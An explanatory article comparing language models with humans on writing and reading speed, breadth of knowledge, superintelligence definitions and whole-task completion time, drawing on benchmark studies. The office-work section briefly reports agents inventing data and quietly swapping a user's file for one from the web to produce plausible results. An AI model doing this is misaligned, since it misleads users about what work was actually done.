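# How language models compare with humans in speed, breadth of knowledge, numbers and quality of reasoning

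## Speed, numbers and quality as three ways to exceed a human mind

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. People use these models to draft letters, look up facts, write software and do research, work that a person could do instead. Comparing the two is hard to do well because a model can outdo a person in several largely unrelated ways. It may finish sooner, work on a thousand jobs at once, reach an idea the person would never have reached, or know more.

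The usual vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford and the author of *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division but is too narrow to qualify. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for such narrow machines, and includes protein-folding predictors among them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, excludes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, for the same reason.

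### Bostrom's three forms

Chapter 3 of the book divides superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes the definition of each.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, a software copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces his passage, in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of human thinking, and the thesis is no better than the one the original person would have written at normal speed.

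A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. Such minds can divide up work, as when different engineers build different components of a space shuttle at the same time. Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* repeats the shuttle example and also counts present-day firms and countries as collective superintelligences. They cannot qualify under the definition, because they are among the existing systems that a collective superintelligence must far outperform. Bostrom set the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, and allowed that today's humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene.

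A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Bostrom explains the idea by pointing to the gap between humans and other animals. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, suggests that if general relativity were still unknown, ten thousand average physicists working together would probably fail to invent it, although Einstein did. This can't be tested, but it illustrates the idea that some results can't be achieved just by adding more people or more time.

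*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three ways to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. It also gives an example in which speed helps more than numbers. A person running at ten times normal speed can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Adding people helps when the work can be divided into parts, but the people doing those parts still have to communicate.

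The line between speed and quality is less firm than the definitions suggest. A person with paper and endless patience could in principle carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so one could say that a smarter machine does nothing a person couldn't do slowly. But the person would have to know which steps to carry out. Speed and quality also differ in practice, because a faster system shortens every thinking task by about the same factor, while a better one may cut some tasks from centuries to minutes and not shorten others at all.

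### How a language model is trained and run

The fast mind Bostrom described was a copy of a brain. Developers build language models differently, which explains why it is so easy to run them fast and in large numbers.

A model is a very large set of numbers, the weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a page of 300 words is about 400 tokens. Given any run of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

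Developers start with random weights and train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log p, which is zero when p is one and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the weights come to encode facts, languages and a fair amount of reasoning. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using examples of good answers and rewards for good results. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international review of AI science, developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements.

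The model writes one token at a time. It calculates the probabilities for the next token, a program picks a likely one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. A 3,000-word memo takes about 4,000 such steps.

Training a leading model is a huge undertaking, but developers do it once and the result is a file. Whoever holds the file can load it onto as many machines as they can pay for. Each running copy is an instance, with its own conversation or task. All instances share what training put into the weights, but in ordinary use they share nothing that has happened since unless somebody passes text from one to another. A firm needs only more computing power to add an instance, whereas to add a tax lawyer it has to find one or wait years for one to qualify. Genewein and colleagues add that operators can copy an AI system's memory as well as its code,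 and can pause an instance and resume it later.

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. It still generates one token at a time, but it generates many more of them, so it takes longer in order to be more accurate. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes such models as generating and comparing several possible outcomes before settling on an answer, which is one possible use of the extra tokens.

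An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, which let it act as well as answer. A program called the harness carries out any command in the model's output, such as a web search or a test of some code. It then adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the job is finished or the budget runs out.

Harnesses complicate the comparison with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that the intelligence credited to a model depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because the bare model is often impossible to isolate and is seldom what people use.

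### Which human, which task, and what stays the same

Anyone who says a language model is "better than humans" is comparing it with particular humans, on a particular task and under particular conditions, whether or not they say which.

The human in the comparison may be an ordinary adult. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the share of them that a system beats. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It found that the systems of October 2025 were narrower than such a person overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

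A different scale, the "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), ranks systems against skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists its thresholds as the 50th percentile for a competent system, the 90th for an expert one and the 99th for a virtuoso. Genewein and colleagues borrow the competent level for their own definition of AGI but describe it as the level of the median human, which is a much lower standard for specialised work. Most adults worldwide can't read Portuguese, for example, so a crude phrasebook program translates it better than the median adult but far worse than the median translator.

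Researchers studying paid work usually hire professionals. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluator METR recruited people with about five years of relevant experience, most of them from leading universities. On the longer sets of tasks, even these professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, or about half. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of office work across 44 occupations, used experts with an average of 14 years' experience.

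The best person available is a still higher standard. Bostrom's 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* measured machines against the best human brains. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in choosing AI experiments, comes close to this standard on a small scale, because at least two experts attempt each task and only the best attempt counts as the baseline.

The most demanding comparison is with an organisation. Groups have advantages over their members even without division of labour. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes that the average of many people's estimates is usually more reliable than any one of them, because random errors cancel. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years,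 and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the experts could win any contest by building a superintelligence and using it to solve the problem.

Bostrom's forms of superintelligence have different baselines. Speed and quality are measured against one human mind, while the collective form has to outperform every existing organisation. A thousand instances of a language model that together outproduce one accountant are therefore still far from collective superintelligence.

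The choice of tasks can determine the result of a comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and that the party making the claim usually picks the set. The GDPval tasks, for instance, are realistic pieces of work that take an expert seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the tasks are fully specified in advance, done at a computer and free of any back-and-forth with colleagues. Beating experts on these tasks is therefore much stronger evidence about self-contained assignments than about a whole job. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test ten mental faculties separately and draw a capability profile, which shows a system's strengths and weaknesses relative to people. Researchers call a very uneven profile "jagged".

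*TasteVal* is a good example of a comparison under closely matched conditions. Its human experts had the same computing budget as the AI systems, the same wall-clock time (the time elapsed from start to finish) and the same AI model to write their code. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. With so much held equal, a difference in scores reflects the choice of experiments more than typing speed.

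Few comparisons between humans and models are matched this closely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to disclose any important difference between the human's test and the model's. Grading people only on questions in their own speciality is one such difference.

Speed needs particular care here, because it means little until quality is fixed. Take a report that an expert writes in ten hours and a model drafts in one. The model looks ten times faster. But somebody has to check the draft, and if it isn't good enough the expert has to write the report after all. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse time savings in this way, with the expert reviewing the output and redoing the failures. If T is the expert's time, m the model's, r the time for review and p the chance that the draft is acceptable, a single try takes on average

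m + r + (1 − p) × T.

Suppose review takes an hour, which is reasonable given that GDPval's graders needed more than that per comparison. If half the drafts are acceptable, a task takes 7 hours on average: 1 for the model's draft, 1 for review and 5 for the expert to redo the unusable drafts. The model's tenfold speed advantage then shrinks to about 1.4. If nine drafts in ten are acceptable, the advantage is 3.3. If only one in ten is, the average rises to 11 hours, longer than the 10 the expert would need working alone. Faster hardware hardly helps, because with half the drafts unusable, even an instant model and review that took no time could only double the expert's speed. Comparing hours can also understate the model's advantage, because it leaves out any improvement on the quality of the expert's work.

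### Breadth of knowledge

Bostrom's scheme has no separate category for how much a system knows. His breadth condition is about performance across many fields rather than knowledge of facts about them, so an encyclopaedia would not meet it.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy count knowledge as part of quality. They warn that an AI with ten gigabytes of storage could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia and would then be "qualitatively superintelligent" in the sense of having all human knowledge to hand. That stretches the term too far, because access to facts doesn't determine how well a system reasons with them. Burnell and colleagues make a better distinction by treating knowledge of the world as part of memory and reasoning as a separate faculty. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research centre at Oxford, also distinguishes a system's capacity to learn from the competence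 it already has. For example, a language model can know a great deal of law and still be slow to learn anything new.

Knowledge is best treated as a fourth dimension that can contribute to any of Bostrom's three forms. A system that already knows a rare drug interaction doesn't have to spend time looking it up. If every copy knows tax law, Korean and plumbing, an operator can give any job to any copy. And a half-forgotten technique from one field sometimes solves a problem in another, which looks like better reasoning. This makes test scores hard to interpret, because a high mark on a law exam may come from recall or from reasoning. The surest way to tell them apart is to set problems that supply all the facts and test only reasoning.

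## How fast language models read and write

A language model's reading speed is the rate at which it processes the text a user supplies, and its writing speed is the rate at which it produces new text. Engineers measure both in tokens per second. On the same hardware, a model can read hundreds of times faster than it can write for one user, whereas people read only four or five times faster than they type.

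### Why writing is slower than reading

A language model is a stack of layers, and every token has to pass through all of them in order. When a user pastes in a 5,000-token report, all the tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them together in the first layer, then in the second, and so on. When the model writes, it has to run through all the layers separately for each new token, because each one depends on the one before it.

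Those trips are slow mainly because of memory. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. When the model reads, the chip fetches a weight once and uses it on thousands of tokens. When the model writes for a single user, the chip fetches the weight, uses it on one token and then has to fetch it again for the next. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post for the chip company Cerebras, identifies this traffic as the bottleneck for large models on GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI. It puts a ceiling on the writing speed for one user:

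tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second. The active weights are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are a small share of the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a DeepLearning.AI article. If each weight takes one byte, writing a token requires fetching 49 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200, a common GPU, can fetch about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so the ceiling is about 163 tokens a second. Storing each weight in half a byte would double that ceiling.

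Reading speed is limited instead by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. For each token, a model needs about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to 98 billion for DeepSeek's model. A B200 can do roughly 4.5 quadrillion such operations a second, enough to read about 46,000 tokens, which is 280 times the limit on writing. The model is too large for one B200, but spreading it over several chips raises both limits by about the same factor. Real systems fall short of both limits, and the article gives the model's actual writing speed as 78.1 tokens a second.

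Reading speed is hard to observe from outside. The nearest public figure is the time to first token, which the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis defines in its *LLM Performance Leaderboard* as the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. That delay includes any time the request spends in a queue or crossing the network.

### How providers trade and raise speed

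Running a model for one user at a time would waste most of the chip's arithmetic, so providers handle many users in a batch. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it to write the next token for everybody. It also has to fetch each user's cache, the stored intermediate results from that user's conversation so far. If the weights take up W bytes, each cache K bytes and there are B users, then each user's speed is at most

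bandwidth ÷ (W + B × K),

and the total output is B times that.

If a chip fetches 5,000 gigabytes a second, and the model has 50 gigabytes of weights, all of them active, plus a one-gigabyte cache for each user, a single user gets at most 98 tokens a second. Serving fifty users at once roughly halves each user's speed, to 50 tokens a second, but raises the total about 25-fold, to 2,500. The slowdown doesn't affect someone reading the replies on a screen, because 50 tokens a second is still about nine times faster than people read. It matters more for an agent that writes thousands of tokens nobody reads as they appear.

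Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode for the company's leading model that is up to 2.5 times faster, at twice the price per token. One way to provide this speed is to use smaller batches, which cost more because each chip then produces fewer tokens in total.

Another method, speculative decoding, gets more than one token out of each pass through the weights. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks the whole draft at once, which it can do because checking text that already exists is a form of reading. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and then supplies one token of its own. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, work out the gain. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft is k tokens long,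 a pass yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens. With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is about 3.4. The bandwidth ceiling then applies to passes rather than tokens. In their experiments the method made a model two to three times faster without changing the quality of its output. It works best on predictable text, where the small model often guesses right.

To get around the memory problem, Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on it, and splits a model's layers across several of these chips so that the weights never have to move. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's model would need at least 37 of them. Er reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second on this hardware, about eleven times the speed of Claude Fable 5, a rival model. In Cerebras's own test, Sol finished a 2,500-question exam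 only seven times as fast as Fable 5, because the time also depends on how much a model writes.

*Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet are aiming for still higher speeds, up to 3,000 tokens a second. So far this is a goal, not a measured speed. Their system combines Cerebras chips with GPUs and sends each phase of a model's run to the kind of chip that suits it, which makes sense because reading needs arithmetic and writing needs bandwidth.

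### Writing speeds in late 2026

The table gives speeds from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as of November 4, 2026. The Intelligence Index is the firm's combined score on a set of difficult tests. The effort setting, in brackets, controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. Words per minute are tokens per second multiplied by 45, assuming three quarters of a word per token. The last column gives the total time to deliver a 500-token answer (about 375 words), including any reasoning beforehand.

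| Model | Intelligence Index | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Seconds for a 375-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 89 | 4,000 | 158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | 94 | 4,200 | 633 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 58 | 91 | 4,100 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 67 | 3,000 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 43 | 50 | 2,300 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | 235 | 10,600 | 282 |
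| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 428 | 19,300 | 7 |
| Celeris-1 | no score | 1,581 | 71,100 | 1 |

The strongest models mostly write between 50 and 100 tokens a second. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later in November and took first place on the index, is just above that range at 103, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. Much faster models exist, but the fastest ones with scores on the index are far weaker. Mercury 2.5 is the second fastest model, after Celeris-1, at 1,178 tokens a second, and neither has a score. Mercury is a diffusion model, a type that drafts a block of text and revises many of its tokens together, so it doesn't have to write one token at a time.

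Speeds published in different weeks aren't always comparable, because Artificial Analysis has changed how it calculates them. It used to count only the time after the first part of a reply had arrived. By November 23, its *Comparison of Models* divided the output by the whole duration of the request. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page from that date, the model's speed at maximum effort is 45 tokens a second, down from 67 in the table. The new definition could account for all of that fall.

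The speeds in the last column of the table include the time a model spends reasoning before its answer begins. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort writes about 4,200 words a minute, but it reasons for more than ten minutes first, so the user receives about 36 words a minute overall, which is slower than an average typist. Gemini 4 Carbon delivers about 140 words a minute at high effort, close to the pace of speech. At medium effort it delivers about 970 and scores only two points lower. The wait reduces the overall speed less when the answer is longer.

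### Human reading, typing and speech

*How Many Words Do We Read Per Minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants. Adults reading English silently averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Reading aloud, they averaged 183. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) found that 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 52 words a minute when copying sentences. People type more slowly when they also have to think of the words. In conversation, people speak at about 150 words a minute.

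At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute. That is about 87 times the average typing speed, 30 times the speed of speech and 19 times the speed of silent reading.

A person takes seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens, and an average typist would take 32 hours to copy it out. A model could write that much in 22 minutes. At the theoretical ceiling worked out above, DeepSeek's model could read the book in about three seconds using the arithmetic capacity of one B200. Reading takes longer in practice, partly because the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the length of the text. If it took a minute, the model would still be 420 times faster than the person.

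People therefore can't keep up with what models write, and faster hardware widens the gap. A model writing 100 tokens a second without pause produces 270,000 words in an hour, which a person would need 19 hours to read and longer to check.

### Words and thoughts

People think without writing anything down, and much of what a model writes needs little thought, so these ratios don't show that a model thinks 19 or 87 times faster than a person.

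One way to compare the two is to count information instead of words. Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in roughly a billion. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A good typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit to what a reader could have guessed, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for several other activities, including playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded.

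By the same measure, a model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 450 characters, and therefore about 450 bits, per second. This is 45 times the human rate, but the ratio only restates the difference in typing speed and doesn't show a 45-fold advantage over the human mind. The measure is also higher for less predictable text, regardless of the text's value. Someone hitting letters at random produces 4.7 bits per keystroke, more than four times as much as someone writing a good essay.

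Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* that Zheng and Meister's estimate for humans leaves out the unconscious processing people need to stand, walk and handle objects. If so, the limit applies to deliberate choices and not to the brain as a whole. The result also depends on how researchers measure predictability. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, put speech at about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. They predicted each syllable only from the one before it, but a listener who follows the whole conversation can predict more, which lowers the number of bits. Zheng and Meister's estimate is a reasonable account of how slowly people act on their decisions, though a poor measure of how much thinking goes into each one.

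Language models write faster than people type, but they appear to do less computation per word. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that 10^15 operations a second is probably enough to match the brain, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. At 10^15, a person speaking at conversational speed, or 0.4 seconds per word, uses 400 trillion operations per word. DeepSeek's model uses about 130 billion, which is some 3,000 times fewer, or about 30 times fewer if the bottom of Carlsmith's range is right. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with the sentence being spoken, so the human figure overstates the thought behind each word. Still, the gap helps explain why models gain so much from writing out long chains of reasoning, since each extra token adds another round of calculation.

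### How well models understand what they read

Reading a book in seconds is an advantage only if the model understands the book, but developers' tests usually measure the narrower ability to find items in a long text. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. A person would need more than 50 hours to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and few people could then recite the fifth of eight poems from memory.

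Finding a passage is easier when the question shares words with it. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) tested models without that help. A hidden sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, and the model would have to answer which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got 99.3% right on short texts but only 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the book in the example above.

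*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human readers on new novels. People who had recently read one of the novels wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. Because the novels were new, the models couldn't have learned the answers from reviews and summaries during training. A model was given the full text and got credit only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Human readers got 97% of pairs right and GPT-4o got 56%. Models did worst on claims that depended on the whole book rather than on a single sentence.

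GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so the gap between models and human readers has probably narrowed a great deal since its release. Near-perfect scores on the eight-needle test don't prove that the gap has closed, because a model can reproduce any poem on request without being able to tell whether a character's motives changed over 400 pages. A person who spends seven hours reading a novel usually can tell, even after forgetting most of its sentences.

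## How fast they finish whole tasks

People waiting for a task to be finished care about the wall-clock time to an acceptable result, including checks and failed attempts. A model that writes 87 times faster than a typist doesn't finish a tax return 87 times sooner, because an agent doing the return also has to open files, wait for software to respond and fix its own mistakes. Somebody then has to check the figures, and if they are wrong, some or all of the work has to be redone.

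### The cost of failed attempts

Suppose an agent takes m minutes per attempt, a person takes r minutes to check the result, and the result is acceptable with probability p. After each failure the person runs the agent again. A second attempt is necessary with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. If the attempts are independent, these terms add up to an average of 1/p attempts, so the expected time is

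(m + r) ÷ p.

If an agent's run takes 30 minutes, checking it takes 15 and 60% of runs succeed, an acceptable result takes 75 minutes on average. Doubling the agent's speed would cut that to 50 minutes, and so would raising its success rate to 90%.

Patwardhan and colleagues apply both this formula and the earlier single-try version, in which the expert takes over after one bad draft, to GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. On the 220 tasks they analysed, experts averaged 404 minutes to do the work and 109 to review a draft. GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, took about four and a half minutes per draft, and 39% of its drafts beat the expert's. Retrying until a draft wins therefore takes (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes, making it 1.39 times as fast as having the expert work alone.

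The table gives their estimates for four OpenAI models, as multiples of the expert's speed. A figure below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without the model.

| Model | Drafts that beat the expert's | Draft alone, ignoring quality | One try, then the expert | Retrying until a draft wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
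| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The ranking reverses when failed drafts are counted. GPT-4o wrote its drafts fastest, but an expert who kept retrying it until a draft was good enough would have taken more than twice as long as one who worked without it. Using the model this way saves time only if p, the chance that a draft is good enough, is greater than (m + r) ÷ T, where m is the time the model takes to write a draft, r is the time the expert takes to review it, and T is the time the expert would take to do the task alone. On these tasks the threshold is about 28%.

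These estimates are strict, because they count a draft as a success only if it beats the expert's. When other experts rated a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The rest were for drafts they considered usable or better than the expert's. If those drafts count as successes, GPT-5's success rate rises to roughly 82%, and trying the model once makes the expert 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.12 times. But the estimates leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which made up about 3% of the ratings.

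The assumption of independent attempts is also doubtful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from the evaluator's software tests, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%, but three tries would be enough for only 62.5% of tasks, compared with 87.5% if attempts were independent. Retrying would never help on the third that it always fails. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would improve the instructions after a failure instead of just repeating them, and would get quicker at reviewing.

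In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can write training material for other models, failures took up most of the time. The agent gets an existing task, such as a software problem, and the record of a target model's six attempts at it. It then has 45 minutes to write a new task that tests the same weaknesses. The new task must have a working automatic check, be more than a reworded copy, and be usefully difficult, meaning that the target model solves it between one and four times out of six.

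Five agents each wrote two new tasks for each of 24 originals. Only 15% to 25% of the new tasks had the right difficulty, and some of those were unusable for other reasons. For Kimi K3, the highest-scoring agent, about 19% were usable. If every attempt used the full 45 minutes, one usable task took nearly four hours, including more than three hours of failed attempts. Giving the strongest agent four times as long raised its score substantially but barely changed the time per usable task, because m and p in the formula rose by about the same factor. Luo and colleagues did not time people on the same job, so the result shows how much time failures add but not whether a person would have been quicker.

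### The parts of a job that don't speed up

Even an agent that never fails can speed up only the part of a job it does. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction f of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

A ten-hour programming job might consist of six hours of writing code, two of waiting for tests to run and two of review by a colleague. An agent that writes code 30 times as fast cuts the six hours to 12 minutes, but the job still takes 4.2 hours, so it is finished only 2.4 times as fast. If the agent wrote the code instantly, that would rise to 2.5. Halving the time for tests and review would help far more, cutting the job from 4.2 hours to 2.2. In GDPval, because review takes 109 minutes, even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly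 could make the expert at most 3.7 times as fast, unless the expert stopped checking.

In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University measured where the time goes when an agent operates a desktop computer. These agents look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard, as a person does. The researchers gave every agent the same type of virtual machine and timed it from when it received its instruction until it finished or reached a limit. The times exclude preparing the machine and checking the result. The main test used 50 of their 295 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of short desktop jobs that includes editing spreadsheets and slides. They picked the 50 so that the agents' scores and ranking would be close to those on the full set.

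OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, averaged a score of 90.8% and a time of 89.5 seconds per task over five rounds. It wrote 1,579 tokens per task, which would take about 32 seconds, or a little over a third of the total, at the 50 tokens a second given in the table of writing speeds above. The desktop took another 12.7 seconds to carry out the agent's actions and return screenshots. Most of the remaining time presumably went to processing the screenshots, network delays and pauses the agent requested.

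The researchers then built a faster connection to the desktop, which cut those 12.7 seconds to 0.3. The average task should then have taken 77 seconds by Amdahl's law, which assumes that speeding up one part leaves the others unchanged. It took 99, because screenshots now arrived before the software had finished responding, which made the agent's own part longer. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without the window in it, and 5.8 seconds later asked for another.

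Taking fewer steps saved time more reliably. At a higher effort setting, Astra took 127 seconds a task when it could send several actions at once and 183 when it had to send them one at a time. It scored 91.6% both ways. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, took 492 seconds a task at low effort and 268 at medium effort, even though it wrote more than twice as many tokens at medium. At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations.

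The usual human reference for OSWorld is a success rate of 72.4% and a time of about 112 seconds, from the original 2024 study. Astra looks more accurate than people and about a fifth quicker, but the figures aren't strictly comparable. The people worked on the original 369 tasks, while Astra worked on 50 that the researchers had selected to represent other agents' scores, not human times. This difference could easily explain the 22-second gap. Astra's score also includes credit for partly finished tasks, but its lead in accuracy is more secure, since reported scores for other models had already reached 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the full set. Agents have certainly become quicker, since *OSWorld-Human*, a 2025 study cited by Aggarwal and colleagues, still found them slower than people.

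The lead in speed appears to be larger on longer jobs. The median task in OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Astra at high effort scored 75.0% on 52 of these tasks and took an average of 914 seconds (about 15 minutes), roughly a sixth of the human time. This comparison too uses different selections of tasks, and a job that is three-quarters finished may be no use until someone completes it.

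### Agents and office workers

Direct comparisons on office work also show that AI agents are much faster than people but produce lower-quality work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers and four agent systems doing the same 16 tasks, including checking attendance records, building a model to predict stock prices and designing a logo. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, using whatever software they liked. The agent systems were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of an open-source agent called OpenHands.

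The agents took between 88.3% and 96.6% less time than the average worker, which made them about 8.5 to 29 times as fast. Part of the reason is that the agents wrote code for nearly everything, including the design tasks, while people mostly used each program's visual interface. The average human recording contained 981 actions and the average agent recording contained 34, though the recording software split human work into smaller pieces.

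The agents' work was worse, and they sometimes finished quickly because they skipped the difficult part. Some invented data to produce a plausible result. Others couldn't read a file the user had supplied, so they used a different one from the web. Fast answers like these can take more time overall than a slow failure, because the user has to discover that something is wrong before redoing the work.

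In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. The test, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, has 100 document, spreadsheet and presentation jobs that an office might give to a junior employee or an intern. Twenty workers did the jobs without AI, and at least two did each job. The human time for a job is the average of the two shortest valid times, and the human score is the best submission's score, so both figures favour the people.

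A program scores each result. A file that doesn't open or isn't usable scores zero. Any other file scores the share of available points it earns, after deductions for damage, such as an unwanted change the user would have to repair. These rules are strict enough that the best human submissions averaged only 27.79 out of 100, and 29% of them scored zero.

The workers averaged 2.32 hours per job. The highest-scoring model, GLM-5.2, took 31 minutes and scored 17.91. Qwen3.7-Plus took 12 minutes and scored nearly as high, 17.51. MiniMax M3 had the lowest score, 13.82, and took 2.28 hours, about as long as the workers. All five models tested were Chinese, with none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results don't show what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

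The retry formula gives a rough estimate of how long people and the model take to produce an acceptable file. If a score above 50 counts as acceptable, 21% of the human submissions and 14% of GLM-5.2's qualified. Without any checking, an acceptable file takes people 2.32 ÷ 0.21, or 11 hours, and the model 3.7 hours, so the model is three times as fast. If somebody spends an hour checking each file, the times rise to 15.8 and 10.9 hours, and the model is only about 1.5 times as fast. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which underestimates the time for both.

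Even when agents finish quickly, their work may fall short of what an employer would accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capability.

### METR's time horizon

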